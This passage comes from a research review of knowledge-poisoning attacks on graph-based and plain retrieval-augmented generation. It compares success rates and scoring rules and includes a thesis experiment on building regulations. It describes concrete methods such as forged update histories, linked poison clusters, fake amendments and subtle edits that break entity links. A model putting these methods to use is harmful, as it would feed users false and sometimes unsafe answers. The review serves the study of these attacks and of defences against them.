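Both assumptions are questionable. A probability close to 1 would mean the passage almost completely determines the claim's wording. Even if a model gave each of the claim's 40 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole claim would have a probability of only about 1.5%. The passage may not be very likely either, because it has to start suggesting that the true answer is out of date.

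A deeper problem is that perplexity is an average over all the tokens, so adding predictable text lowers it even if the false claim's own tokens are no more probable than before. Suppose each token in the claim keeps a probability of 1/10, and the added passage has the same number of tokens, each with a probability of 1/2. The combined perplexity is √20, or about 4.5, less than half of the original 10. The inequality doesn't show that the model is more likely to accept the claim.

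Chen and colleagues give no measured perplexities to support the argument, but an ablation provides better evidence that the forged history helps the attack. On Graph-Story questions, with LightRAG's local search, the full attack succeeded 63.3% of the time. The rate fell to 45.4% without the passage that leads up to the true fact, and to 46.5% without the passage that leads from the true fact to the false claim. With both passages removed, it was 36.6%, almost the same as PoisonedRAG's 36.8%.

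Some of this drop could be an effect of length, since removing a passage also shortens the text. In a separate test on nano-GraphRAG, Chen and colleagues found that success rose quickly as the poison text grew to about 100 words and then leveled off. A fair comparison would require replacing the passage with an equal amount of other relevant text.

The rankings are another hint that the history helps persuade the model. With LightRAG's local search, a poison text ranked first for only 4.9% of Graph-Medical questions and in the top ten for 69.1%, yet the attack succeeded on 57.4%. Assuming that poison texts outside the top ten never work, the model gave the attacker's answer in about five out of six cases where one was in the top ten, even though something else usually ranked higher.

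### Linking the poisoned clusters

A second version of KEPo attacks several questions together and comes closer to the idea of shared reach. It compares the attacker's false answers and selects the most similar pairs. It then finds the entity with the most links in the small graph that each poison text would produce. A language model invents relations between these central entities, which joins several small poisoned clusters into one large one. Chen and colleagues expect the larger cluster to rank higher and each false claim to support the others.

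The benefit was small. With local search, linking raised the average success rate from 72.2% to 73.1% on nano-GraphRAG and from 65.3% to 67.0% on LightRAG. It also raised the rate from 79.8% to 80.8% on plain retrieval, where there are no clusters to link. The gains on the graph systems are therefore weak evidence that the larger cluster had any effect.

Adding more texts to a cluster also helped less after the fifth linked text, and the success rate fell slightly at eight. Chen and colleagues suggest that by then the texts had too little in common to reinforce one another. There may therefore be a limit on how many unrelated questions an attacker can usefully link.

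### Local-search results and the lower figures for GRAGPoison

Chen and colleagues compared KEPo with three earlier attacks. The table gives success rates for local search on nano-GraphRAG, under the paper's strict, targeted scoring. The one-text attack comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

| Attack | Graph-Story | Graph-Medical | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
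| PoisonedRAG | 51.5% | 15.2% | 53.6% | 40.1% |
| One-text attack | 48.5% | 34.2% | 79.7% | 54.1% |
| GRAGPoison | 52.4% | 28.7% | 80.2% | 53.8% |
| KEPo | 70.3% | 63.2% | 83.2% | 72.2% |
| KEPo with linked clusters | 71.2% | 64.3% | 83.9% | 73.1% |

KEPo has a large lead on Graph-Story and Graph-Medical, but on MuSiQue it is only three or four points ahead of GRAGPoison and the one-text attack. It also did best on average with local search on LightRAG and on HippoRAG 2. With global search on nano-GraphRAG, its average was only 31.7%. On questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, KEPo averages 63.1% with local search on nano-GraphRAG, compared with 48.6% for GRAGPoison. The attacker doesn't need an especially capable model to write the texts. On LightRAG, texts by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, did only two or three points worse than texts by GPT-4o with local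 search, and five to nine points worse with global search.

GRAGPoison's average of 53.8% differs greatly from the results Liang and colleagues reported. It is also slightly lower than the average for the one-text attack, which doesn't use a graph. If GRAGPoison really performed this badly, shared relations would give an attacker little advantage.

The two teams tested GRAGPoison under quite different conditions. Chen and colleagues had to reimplement it from its description, and they allowed one poison text per target question. This could leave too little room for the supporting relations. In the original ablation, removing those relations weakened the attack by 40 to 60 points. A separate budget for each question also doesn't reflect the advantage of using one false relation for several questions. Chen and colleagues attacked nano-GraphRAG instead of Microsoft GraphRAG, and their scoring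 rejects many answers that Liang and colleagues would count as successes.

On MuSiQue, these differences don't seem to matter much. GRAGPoison succeeded on 80.2% of questions in one paper and 89.2% in the other, and stricter scoring alone could explain the nine-point gap. The poor average comes mainly from Graph-Medical, where many answers are lists and an attack that adds one false item to several correct ones counts as a failure under the strict scoring. KEPo's texts cast doubt on the entire old answer, which suits this kind of question better.

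Neither set of figures can safely be taken as GRAGPoison's true success rate, since one comes from its inventors and the other from a group with a rival attack. An independent test of GRAGPoison's original code, with the strict scoring and a budget shared across questions, would be more informative.

### Whether the reach comes from the graph

If one false relation can spoil several answers, the graph may not be the reason. Questions about Stuxnet depend on the same fact whether a system stores it in a graph or in a paragraph, so a false paragraph could also mislead a plain retrieval system on several questions. PoisonedRAG doesn't exploit this because it tailors its texts to individual questions, so comparing it with GRAGPoison mixes the effect of the type of source with that of the attacker's strategy.

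The graph could still make it easier for one falsehood to affect several questions. A plain retriever compares each question with the whole passage, so a passage about how Stuxnet works may rank poorly for a question about preventing it. Local search only has to match the question to the Stuxnet entity, and then it collects the relations around that entity. Measuring this advantage would require planting the same falsehood in both kinds of system and counting how many questions each one gets wrong.

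Chen and colleagues came close to such a test, although they measured success for each question separately. They also ran the attacks designed for graphs against plain retrieval.

| Attack | Plain retrieval | nano-GraphRAG, local search | HippoRAG 2 | LightRAG, local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAGPoison | 79.5% | 53.8% | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| KEPo | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.7% | 65.3% |

Both attacks worked better on plain text than on any of the graph systems, the opposite of what one would expect if graphs were easier to poison. KEPo narrows the gap but does not close it. HE predicted that shared relations would make graph poisoning more dangerous, but at an equal budget on LightRAG, graph poisoning succeeded on 22 of 150 targets, compared with 33 for text poisoning.

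Other work supports parts of the case for greater reach. In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that store what they learn from conversations in a shared graph. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends one message to try to change the answer another user gets later. The message contains a false relation that has the same entity as a true one and a matching type, but a conflicting value. One example concerns whether nitric oxide is crucial to the effects of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. The memory system stores both relations next to each other and leaves the language model to deal with the conflict.

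On Mem0, a widely used memory system, this attack produced the attacker's chosen output 93.8% of the time on average, 50.3 percentage points more than the best earlier attack. This is good evidence that a well-placed competing relation can be very effective. But each attack targeted one question, so the result gives little evidence of how many other answers the same relation could spoil.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LogicPoison*, replace entities with others of the same type, such as one person with another, both at the graph's most connected points, which many lines of reasoning pass through, and at the links that particular questions need. They report that this damages answers more than earlier attacks do while the text still reads naturally. Damaging a hub is probably the most direct way to affect many questions, but swapping names requires changing text already in the corpus,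 which someone who can only add a new web page can't do.

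## The view that write access matters more than format

The arguments so far concern poison that is already in the source. On a third view, most of the risk is decided earlier, by who may write to the source, how new content is checked before it goes in, and whether the content keeps its provenance, the record of where it came from. The content's format, whether prose, triples, images or code, matters much less on this view.

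Suppose one furniture shop builds a picture search from photographs its staff take, while another also includes photographs that customers upload with their reviews. Both shops search captioned images, perhaps with the same software, but a stranger can plant a false caption only in the second shop's collection.

The chance of a successful attack is a product of two factors:

P(attack works) = P(poison is in the source) × P(attack works | poison is in the source)

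Researchers who test these attacks usually insert the poison themselves, so the first factor equals 1 and they measure only the second. Format does affect the second factor. In Chen and colleagues' tests, PoisonedRAG's success rate averaged about 80% on plain retrieval and 33% on LightRAG with local search. But the first factor could vary far more. If half of all false entries survived in a graph that anyone can edit, the attack would work on about 17% of questions. If 1 in 100 survived in a text collection where a specialist approves every entry, it would work on about 0.8%, even though text is the easier format to poison.

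Those survival rates are invented, and real ones are scarce. Wikidata has some of the best evidence.

### Who can edit Wikidata

Anyone can edit Wikidata, with or without an account. It had more than 120 million items in August 2025, with 300 to 1,100 edits every minute, according to *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026). *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) reports that about 24,000 registered editors, 20,000 anonymous editors and 100 bots are active each month, and that the bots make 52% of the edits.

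Changing or deleting triples on Wikidata generally doesn't require extra permission, though Zhao and colleagues assume it does. In a sample of human edits studied in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025), anonymous users made 24% of the changes to existing content and 14% of the removals.

In 2017, a vandal edited Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria, and the change reached people who had never visited the site. Trokhymovych and colleagues recount that iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got the answer "Despacito", a popular song at the time.

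Wikidata semi-protects some items, which stops anonymous users and very new accounts from editing them. The community agreed to semi-protect every item that at least 500 Wikimedia pages use, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the project's task tracker. A commenter there dates the policy to 2019 and adds that administrators had been reluctant to protect these items because many contributors to other Wikimedia projects don't have established Wikidata accounts. The threshold counts only Wikimedia's own pages, so an item about a rare drug might appear on ten of them and stay open to everyone, yet still supply a chatbot's answers to thousands of patients.

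### How much vandalism there is and how long it lasts

The overall vandalism figures for Wikidata are old. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) covers about 82 million human edits made between October 2012 and June 2016. Privileged editors had used rollback, a tool for undoing vandalism, on about 198,000 of these, or 0.24%. A manual check found that 86% of the rolled-back edits were vandalism. Heindorf and colleagues estimated that rollback had missed another 800,000 cases. On these figures, about 1.2% of edits were vandalism and rollback undid fewer than one in five of them, although other editors may have repaired some of the rest without it.

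Trokhymovych and colleagues report revert rates of 6% to 8% for 2021 to 2023. These rates overstate how often editors revert changes across Wikidata, because they kept all the reverted edits that passed their filters but only a sample of the unreverted ones.

Heindorf and colleagues compare their 0.2% vandalism rate with about 7% for Wikipedia, which exaggerates how much safer triples are than prose. The Wikipedia figure comes from people reviewing a sample of edits by hand, which finds vandalism that rollback misses. With the missed edits included, the comparison is closer to 1.2% against 7%.

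It may be fairer to compare two parts of Wikidata. Each item has a head, which contains names and descriptions in ordinary language, and a body, which contains structured statements and links to Wikipedia. Editors rolled back 0.60% of edits to heads and 0.15% of edits to bodies. Structure may deter vandals, but the website's design probably matters too. Vandalism of heads fell around April 2015, and Heindorf and colleagues think this was because a redesign made it less obvious how to edit names and descriptions.

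The best evidence on how quickly editors undo bad edits is for English Wikipedia, where edits also go live immediately. *HelloFresh* reports about 7 million Wikipedia edits in January 2024, of which users reverted about 300,000, or 4%. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that, for edits between January 2021 and June 2022, about 35% of reverts took more than 30 minutes and about 32% took more than an hour. These figures leave out bad edits that nobody reverted. For Wikidata, the first results in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis of revert time and number changes over time for wikidata* excluded reverts that took more than 48 hours, which matter most for poisoning.

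Even a short delay in reverting a false triple can let it reach other systems, because many of them work from a periodic copy of the site. Reverting the edit on the site doesn't correct a copy saved while the triple was live.

### The tools that catch bad edits

Volunteers called patrollers check new edits to Wikidata. Since 2016, a machine-learning system called ORES has helped them by estimating how likely an edit is to be damaging. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) described a classifier that caught 89% of vandalism while reducing patrollers' workload by 98%. The classifier relied heavily on who had made the edit, which fits the view that the writer matters most.

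Trokhymovych and colleagues' newer model, Graph2Text, examines the content more closely. It converts each changed triple into text, has a language model assess it, and combines the result with information about the editor. Graph2Text gave a reverted edit a higher risk score than one that editors had kept 92.4% of the time. Patrollers would have to review 29% of all edits to find 99% of the bad ones with Graph2Text, compared with 55% using ORES. A version that used only the content did about as well as one that used only the editor's details and other metadata.

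Graph2Text has scored new Wikidata edits in a public stream since July 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions*. It can't replace the patrollers. Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, roughly half of them from people, so reviewing 29% of the human edits would still mean checking more than 100,000 a day.

The model also learned from edits that people had reverted, so it is probably best at spotting the kinds of vandalism that patrollers already recognize. A plausible false employer or date of birth, added from an established account, would be harder to catch. In the paper's data, editors reverted additions less often than changes or removals. That may only mean that most additions are honest, but Zhao and colleagues' attacker only needs to make additions.

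### How images and code get in

Large image collections often start with a crawler that saves pictures from web pages along with nearby text, such as the description that screen readers read aloud. Whoever runs the page writes that description. The collectors may then use a model such as CLIP to discard pairs in which the text doesn't fit the picture. But text can fit a picture and still contain false claims, so a photograph of a chair could easily pass with a caption that names the chair correctly and gives a false safety warning.

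Some image collections distribute web addresses instead of the pictures. If a domain name expires, its next owner can put a different picture at the old address, and anyone who downloads the collection afterwards will get the new picture with the old caption. Recording the address therefore isn't enough to establish where the picture came from.

The public repositories that supply example libraries for code vary in how carefully their code is reviewed. On a site such as GitHub, anyone with an account can publish their own repository without approval. Adding code to an established project is harder, because the project's maintainers normally review it first. If a library's builder collects functions from both kinds of repository without recording where each came from, nobody can tell which functions were reviewed.

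Answer sites such as Stack Overflow are another route. Any registered user can post a solution, and others vote on it, usually because it solved their problem, which insecure code can also do. Developers copy answers into their own projects, often without a link back, so later warnings or corrections on the site don't reach the copies. A crawler may then collect the old version from a repository that looks unrelated.

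### Keeping the origin attached

Cortés and colleagues explain that a Wikidata statement can include references to supporting sources and a rank of normal, preferred or deprecated. Wikidata also keeps each item's full edit history, but all except one of the standard download formats omit it. A developer who loads one of those formats can see the latest version of each item, including the references for its statements, but not who added a statement or when.

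Reusers can also drop the references. The Signpost (2015) pointed out that Wikidata's license, unlike Wikipedia's, doesn't require reusers to tell readers where the data came from.

False data can also move from one format to another. Farda Sarbas (2024) found that Wikidata's bots often import data from Wikipedia, so a false entry in an article could become a triple without the attacker editing the graph. For that attacker, the rules for editing Wikipedia matter as much as the rules for editing Wikidata.

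Wikimedia has started adding the estimated risk of a revert to Wikidata records so that recipients can treat suspicious edits with caution, as described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata*. The score is optional, and a record still goes out if the scoring service doesn't respond.

### The source-label test

Liang and colleagues tested whether this kind of warning helps a language model resist poison. They added a sentence to each passage rating its trustworthiness, 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones, and attacked Microsoft GraphRAG with GRAGPoison. On MuSiQue, the attack's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

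Two defenses that ignored the source of the text barely helped on the same dataset. Rewording the user's question lowered the attack's success rate by 1.5 points, and letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered it by 2.1. Perplexity was little better than chance at separating poison written by GPT-4o from clean text. If wording is such a weak sign of poisoning, information about the source is especially valuable.

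But the labels were unrealistically accurate, because the experimenters knew which passages were poisoned. A real system would have to judge each source by its history or reputation, and it would sometimes be wrong. If it gave the poison the highest rating for half of the questions, and the attack worked on those as well as it did without labels, the overall success rate would be about 67%. The system might also give honest sources low ratings and lead the model to ignore correct facts, an effect that Liang and colleagues did not measure.

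Labels are also harder to keep in an extracted graph, where one entity description may combine passages from many sources. Liang and colleagues suggest storing a trust level with each entity, relationship and summary and using it to rank material, but they tested only the added sentences. An attacker could imitate these sentences, so a working system would need to keep its trust levels separate from the text. A stricter use of provenance is to keep a manifest of approved documents and discard everything else.

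### Where the argument is weaker

Even with nearly ideal labels, the attack still worked on 45.7% of the questions, so labeling a passage as less trustworthy evidently doesn't always stop a model from using it. That figure may include some ordinary mistakes, since Liang and colleagues don't specify whether any wrong answer counted as a successful attack in this test. A score of 3 out of 5 is also a mild warning, and a lower score might have worked better.

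Trusted sources also contain errors. Zhao and colleagues point out that even a graph that outsiders cannot edit may contain false triples, because the software that builds it can misread a document or confuse two entities with similar names. A citation to a respected journal can also become misleading if the journal later retracts the paper. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examined 845 problematic citations to retracted papers. Editors had removed 55% of them and added a note about the retraction to 12%, but 33% remained uncorrected. For citations added before the retraction, the median time to a correction was 3.68 years, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. The provenance of all these citations was intact, but it helped readers only if someone rechecked the source.

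The most serious difficulty for this view is that equal write access can have unequal effects. Chen and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG with the same number of texts per question on every system, but it worked far less often on the graph systems than on plain text. Write access was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference.

Format also affects what can be checked on entry. Software can check a triple against schema constraints, but a paragraph is much harder to check automatically. A constraint could stop someone from entering a footballer as Bulgaria's national anthem, but it might well have accepted "Despacito" because it is a song.

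## Text and graph poisoning compared at the same budget

Attacks designed for graphs have beaten PoisonedRAG on graph systems, but mostly in tests run by the people who invented them. HE, who had no graph attack to promote, compared the two approaches on one system in a master's thesis dated November 2026. With the same number of planted passages per question, text poisoning succeeded on 33 of 150 questions and graph poisoning on 22. HE had preregistered the opposite prediction, that graph poisoning would succeed more often.

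### The building-regulations study

HE built a LightRAG system on the UK government's Approved Documents, which give guidance on meeting the building regulations, and their accompanying manual. The software split these into 850 chunks, from which a DeepSeek model extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relationships. The same commercial model service also answered the questions.

Of the 150 questions, 120 have numerical answers, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. HE wrote the questions and chose a false value for each before the first attack. The main predictions date from 4 October 2026. HE fixed the budget for this comparison three days later, before running the graph attack.

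Both attacks add five passages per question, and LightRAG indexes them like any other document. They differ in what the passages contain:

- **The text attack** follows PoisonedRAG. Each passage repeats the question and adds a paragraph that states the false value in the style of the official guidance.
- **The graph attack** adapts GRAGPoison, which plants false relations that several questions share. It picks an entity that appears in more than one part of the guidance, such as hot water, and gives it a competing relation that conflicts with the real rule about where a requirement applies. The passages don't repeat the question.

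HE could not build a graph attack for seven of the questions and counted those as failures.

The system answered every question three times because the model's provider offers no control over randomness. The attack succeeds on a question only if at least two of the three answers contain the false value, omit the correct one and aren't refusals. None of 450 answers from the unpoisoned system met all three conditions, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate the figures.

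### How often the correct value disappeared

Answers lacked the correct value much more often than they gave the attacker's value in its place. The percentages below cover all answers to questions that HE could attack.

| | Text attack | Graph attack |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with poison | 150 | 143 |
| Correct value missing | 61% | 51% |
| Correct value missing and false value present | 24% | 17% |
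| Questions on which the attack succeeded | 33 of 150 | 22 of 150 |

Ordinary mistakes explain only a small part of the first percentage row. Without poison, the system gave fully correct answers about 88% of the time, so at most about 12% of answers could have lacked the correct value.

The gap between the attacks is proportionally wider when the scoring also requires the false value to appear, perhaps partly because the passages make different claims. The text attack states the false value outright as a rule, while the graph attack argues about where a rule applies. This argument could easily confuse the model without leading it to the specific false value.

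The two-out-of-three rule also excludes some successful attacks. The text attack worked all three times on 19 questions and twice on 14, for the total of 33. It worked once on another 24, so someone who asked a question only once could have received the false value on any of 57 questions.

HE also tested the text attack with smaller budgets. One passage per question produced the false value in 13% of answers, three passages in 16% and five in 24%. Even a single passage always reached the model, so better retrieval can't explain the increase. With five passages, poison made up more of the evidence, about 42% of the sources an answer cited instead of 22%. HE tested the graph attack only with five passages, where it did about as well as the text attack did with three.

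### Why the reverse claim is not established

Both attacks targeted the same questions, so HE could compare them question by question.

| | Graph attack succeeded | Graph attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Text attack succeeded** | 13 | 20 |
| **Text attack failed** | 9 | 108 |

The 13 questions on which both attacks worked and the 108 on which neither did give no information about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 29. If the attacks were equally effective, each of these questions would be as likely to fall to one as to the other, like a coin toss. The probability that the text attack would win at least 20 of 29 tosses is

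p = Σ C(29, j) / 2²⁹, for j from 20 to 29

which is about 0.031. For the direction that HE had predicted, the corresponding probability is 0.988, so the data give no support to the claim that graph poisoning works better.

The p-value of 0.031 is weaker evidence for the opposite claim than it looks. HE had not predicted that text would win, so the test should allow for a difference in either direction, which doubles the p-value to about 0.061. The comparison was also one of seven main tests, and testing many claims makes a lucky result more likely. HE used the Holm correction, which starts by requiring a p-value below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Both 0.031 and 0.061 are well above that threshold.

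Leaving out the seven questions the graph attack couldn't target weakens the reverse claim further. The text attack then leads by only 31 to 22, and the doubled figure rises to about 0.12. We can reasonably conclude that this graph attack was no better than the text attack here and may have been worse.

### Whether the graph attack had a fair chance

The graph attack did not claim that its false relation was more recent than the true one. Liang and colleagues found that this claim was the most effective part of GRAGPoison's cover story, though the supporting relations contributed more to the attack as a whole. HE left the claim out on purpose, to test the graph rather than the persuasiveness of a supposed update. That makes the experiment cleaner, but the result provides little evidence about GRAGPoison at full strength.

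The budget may not have suited GRAGPoison either. By default, the method writes three versions of each false relation, adds text about five supporting entities, and uses this text to attack several questions. HE gave every question its own five passages, which allows a fair comparison of success per question but doesn't test how many questions a single false relation can affect.

Relatively few questions had an attacked entity that was shared with another target. HE later divided the 143 questions by whether the attacked entity was also used for another target in the same half of the experiment.

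| | Questions | Text attack | Graph attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity shared with another target | 60 | 11 (18%) | 9 (15%) |
| Entity not shared | 83 | 20 (24%) | 13 (16%) |

The graph attack came closer to the text attack when targets shared an entity, as expected from GRAGPoison's logic, but still didn't beat it. The gap shrank by 5.1 points (95% interval −8.9 to 19.2), so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Sharing an entity is also a weaker condition than sharing a relation, because two questions can both mention hot water but depend on different facts about it.

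Another problem is that LightRAG reads passages and the graph together. The "text" attack's passages went through the same extraction as everything else and added 7,186 relationships to the graph, more than the graph attack's 6,416. The graph attack's passages also reached the model as ordinary text in nearly every case. HE therefore compared two ways of writing poisoned passages, and the results can't show how much of the damage came through the text and how much through the graph.

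### The text attack with the graph turned off

HE later repeated the text attack in a LightRAG mode that retrieves passages by similarity alone, without using the graph. Without poison, the system attempted 71 of the 75 attacked questions and answered 65 correctly. With five poisoned passages per question, it answered 53 of the 75 correctly, so the attack doesn't need a graph to work.

With the graph turned on, the correct value was missing from 60% of answers to the same 75 questions with the same poison, so at most 40% could have been right. Without the graph, 71% were right. If these figures are comparable, the graph made the text attack considerably more harmful, which is the opposite of what Liang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found for PoisonedRAG.

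HE doesn't draw that conclusion, because the run without the graph asked each question only once and its answers were scored differently. Those differences seem unlikely to account for 30 points, though. Poison may have had more influence because it reached the model twice, once as a passage and again in the graph's descriptions. A matched run with three repeats and the same scoring would settle whether the gap is real, and it would take little effort.

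### Three fabricated amendments

HE separately tested the missing claim of recency in three cases, each using a forged "2026 amendment" that changed one value in the guidance. It ran each question three times on the main system and three times on a larger one built from 70 documents, including genuine amendments.

| Provision | Real value | Forged value | Scored correct | Scored partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
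| Travel distance in a small block of flats | 4.5 m | 3.5 m | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Width of certain escape stairs | 800 mm | 900 mm | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Height of guarding at roof edges | 1,100 mm | 1,000 mm | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

All 18 answers repeated the forged value and presented it as current. However, none counted as a successful attack under the study's definition, and ten received full marks. A typical answer said that the stair width was 800 mm in the 2019 edition and that the 2026 amendment had replaced it with 900 mm. This answer passed because it included the correct value, but a builder who followed it would use the wrong one.

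The roof case is the most worrying of the three because its forgery would lower a barrier that stops people from falling. The other two forgeries make the rules stricter, which would mostly waste money. The cases show that the scoring can miss an attack completely, but three hand-picked cases can't establish a success rate, and HE doesn't report one.

They also complicate the complaint that the graph attack did not claim its facts were more recent. Such a claim would probably have made the attack more persuasive, but the model might then have mentioned the old value as out of date, and the strict test would have counted the attack as a failure. GRAGPoison's original texts encourage this kind of answer because they name the old fact and say it no longer holds. The full attack could therefore have done more harm in this study and still scored lower.

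It is also unclear how HE scored answers with several values. The stair question asks for three widths, and the forgery changes one. HE defines an attack as successful only if the answer contains none of the required values, so an answer with two correct widths and one false one would not count, but the actual test may have checked only the altered value. One run of the graph attack without defenses has 34 successful answers, while HE's analysis of expressed certainty counts only 16 wrong answers on a poisoned system without defenses.

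Scoring can also exaggerate an attack's success. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) studied plain text retrieval with one poisoned passage per question. A search for the attacker's answer found it in 60 of 100 responses, both with and without the TrustRAG defense. A language model judged that 35 responses endorsed that answer without the defense and 11 with it. Many of the defended responses mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it.

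HE's test avoids some of these false alarms by requiring the correct value to be absent, but this also makes it miss the forged amendments. For building regulations, a better test would judge which value an answer presents as the one to use today. A second language model checked HE's scoring and agreed on 50 of 58 answers, but these were answers to explanatory questions, so the check doesn't cover the numerical questions that make up most of the study.

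### Other comparisons on LightRAG

Two other groups ran both PoisonedRAG and GRAGPoison on LightRAG, and both found that GRAGPoison, the graph attack, did better. The figures from Liang and colleagues are averages over their four datasets, and those from Chen and colleagues are averages over three datasets with local search.

| Study | PoisonedRAG | GRAGPoison | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
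| HE | 22% | 15% | False value present and correct value absent, in at least two of three answers |
| Chen and colleagues | 33% | 49% | The attacker's answer, with nothing that conflicts with it |
| Liang and colleagues | 60% | 85% | Any wrong answer |

Neither of these comparisons is as well matched as HE's. Liang and colleagues let GRAGPoison share poison between questions, and Chen and colleagues gave it one text per question against PoisonedRAG's five. Their results are still hard to dismiss, because the graph attack beat PoisonedRAG in Chen and colleagues' test despite using fewer texts.

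The two studies seem to disagree mainly about the graph attack. Under Liang and colleagues' scoring, which counts any answer without the correct value as a success, the text attack in HE's study succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 60% for PoisonedRAG in Liang and colleagues' study. The graph attack succeeded 51% of the time in HE's study, far below the 85% in theirs. The corpora are too different for the close match on text to prove much. But a weaker version of GRAGPoison, or questions that suit it badly, would produce this pattern. Liang and colleagues' questions mostly require two connected facts, whereas each of HE's depends on a particular provision, which often leaves no intermediate fact to attack.

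Chen and colleagues also tested a one-text attack. Its average success rate was higher than GRAGPoison's in all five of their graph settings, though only barely in one. With global search on LightRAG, the one-text attack averaged 42.3%, compared with 36.9% for GRAGPoison and 50.3% for KEPo, another attack designed for graphs.

The results also depend on the type of question. On MuSiQue, where questions require several connected facts, GRAGPoison scored 76.3% against LightRAG with local search, compared with 64.5% for the one-text attack. On the medical questions, GRAGPoison scored 29.7%, compared with 50.3% for the one-text attack.

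Luo and colleagues compared an adapted GRAGPoison with simple text poisoning on the shared memory of AI agents, but the two attacks had unequal budgets. In the graph attack, the attacker could send one message with the false relation and up to three more to support it, which was more support than the text attack had.

HE's study is the only one of these to fix the corpus, the number of passages and the scoring rule in advance. But it is a single thesis that tested one system and one language model on one country's building rules, and the person who ran the attacks also wrote the questions. It is good evidence against the general claim that graph poisoning beats text poisoning at an equal budget, but much weaker evidence about full-strength GRAGPoison on questions that share relations, where the other two groups' results still favor the graph attack.

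## How injected text passes through entity extraction into descriptions and community summaries

A system such as Microsoft GraphRAG or LightRAG can show the model a planted sentence twice, once in an ordinary passage and once through the graph. HE compared text and graph poisoning but could not separate these two routes. The passage route works much as it does in plain retrieval. On the graph route, software and a language model process the sentence several times before anyone asks a question, and each step can remove it, dilute it or give it more influence.

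Suppose, in an invented example, that a corpus says Calder & Sons built Harwick Bridge. Someone publishes a page claiming that Morrow Engineering built it, hoping that the system will give Morrow's name to anyone who asks. The steps below follow Microsoft GraphRAG unless the text names another system.

### Extraction

The software cuts the page into chunks, and a language model lists the entities and relationships in each one. The model should find Morrow Engineering, Harwick Bridge and a relationship between them. If it misses the sentence, the claim is lost here.

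An attacker can reduce that risk by spreading the claim over several chunks, which gives the model several chances to extract it. Liang and colleagues' attack, GRAGPoison, did this by shuffling its texts so that those about the same relation were not adjacent. Without the shuffling, the success rate fell by 4.2 points on average and by 7.8 points on medical questions.

Extraction can also turn one planted passage into many relationships in the graph. In HE's text attack, each passage added nearly ten on average, assuming the reported total covers both halves of the experiment.

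### Matching names, and edits that break the match

GraphRAG merges entities only when their names match exactly, so the attacker's choice of name determines where the false relationship attaches. If the corpus already mentions "Morrow Engineering" and the planted page uses the same name, the relationship is added to the existing entity, which has other links. If the page instead uses "Morrow Engineering Ltd" and the model keeps the longer name, the graph gains a new entity whose only link is to the bridge.

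Exact matching also lets an attacker remove a true link from the graph without stating anything false. Suppose a clean passage says that Calder & Sons finished the bridge and that "it" then built the town's waterworks. The model resolves "it" to Calder & Sons and links the firm to the waterworks. If someone changes "it" to "a local contractor", the model may create a separate entity with that name and link the waterworks to that instead. The system could then no longer follow the graph from the bridge through its builder to the waterworks.

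Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, built an untargeted attack from edits of this kind. A language model lists the words in each chunk that refer to each entity and proposes small rewrites that loosen the connection. It may replace a pronoun with a vague phrase, alter the form of a name or reorder clauses. The attacker then extracts entities and relationships from the original chunk and from each rewrite, and keeps the rewrite with the highest score:

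I = α · S_entity + β · S_relation + γ · (1 − S_vec)

S_entity and S_relation measure how much the extracted entities and relationships differ between the two versions. S_vec is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The weights were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. To compute the three measures, the attacker needs the text and an extraction model, but not the victim's graph.

Wen and colleagues say that the formula favors rewrites close in meaning to the original, but as printed, its last term gives a higher score to less similar rewrites. This could be a misprint. If it isn't, the chosen edits may have changed the meaning more than the description suggests.

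The attack roughly halved the share of questions that each system answered correctly:

| Text behind the graph | Microsoft GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95% | 90% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 85% | 85% |
| References to entities weakened | 50% | 45% |

Wen and colleagues report changing 60 of the 134,072 words in Wikipedia's page on the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 of the 94,496 words in *The Little Prince*, or less than 0.05% of each. The total for *The Little Prince* may be a count of characters, since the English book has only about 17,000 words. In that case the edits still came to only about 0.2% of the book.

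The test used only 20 to 30 questions per document. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a set of 20. With 20 questions, the fall from 95% to 50% would be a difference of nine questions. That is a large effect for so few edits, but its exact size is uncertain.

It is also unclear how the edits did the damage. On the war page, only 56% of the entities and 28% of the relationships in Microsoft GraphRAG's original graph survived. But a language model can extract different entities from the same text on different runs, and Wen and colleagues don't report how much the graph changes when they rebuild it from unedited text. They attribute the damage to the edits splitting one entity into several, which should increase the number of entities, but the number fell in all four graphs they tested, for example from 347 to 327 on the war page. Many entities may have been renamed or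 lost instead.

The synonym test is the best evidence that the type of edit matters, because its edits also required a new graph but lowered each system's score by only 5 or 10 points.

### Merging the descriptions

Once the names match, the language model combines everything in the corpus about an entity into one description. The false sentence can enter the descriptions of Morrow, Harwick Bridge and the relationship between them.

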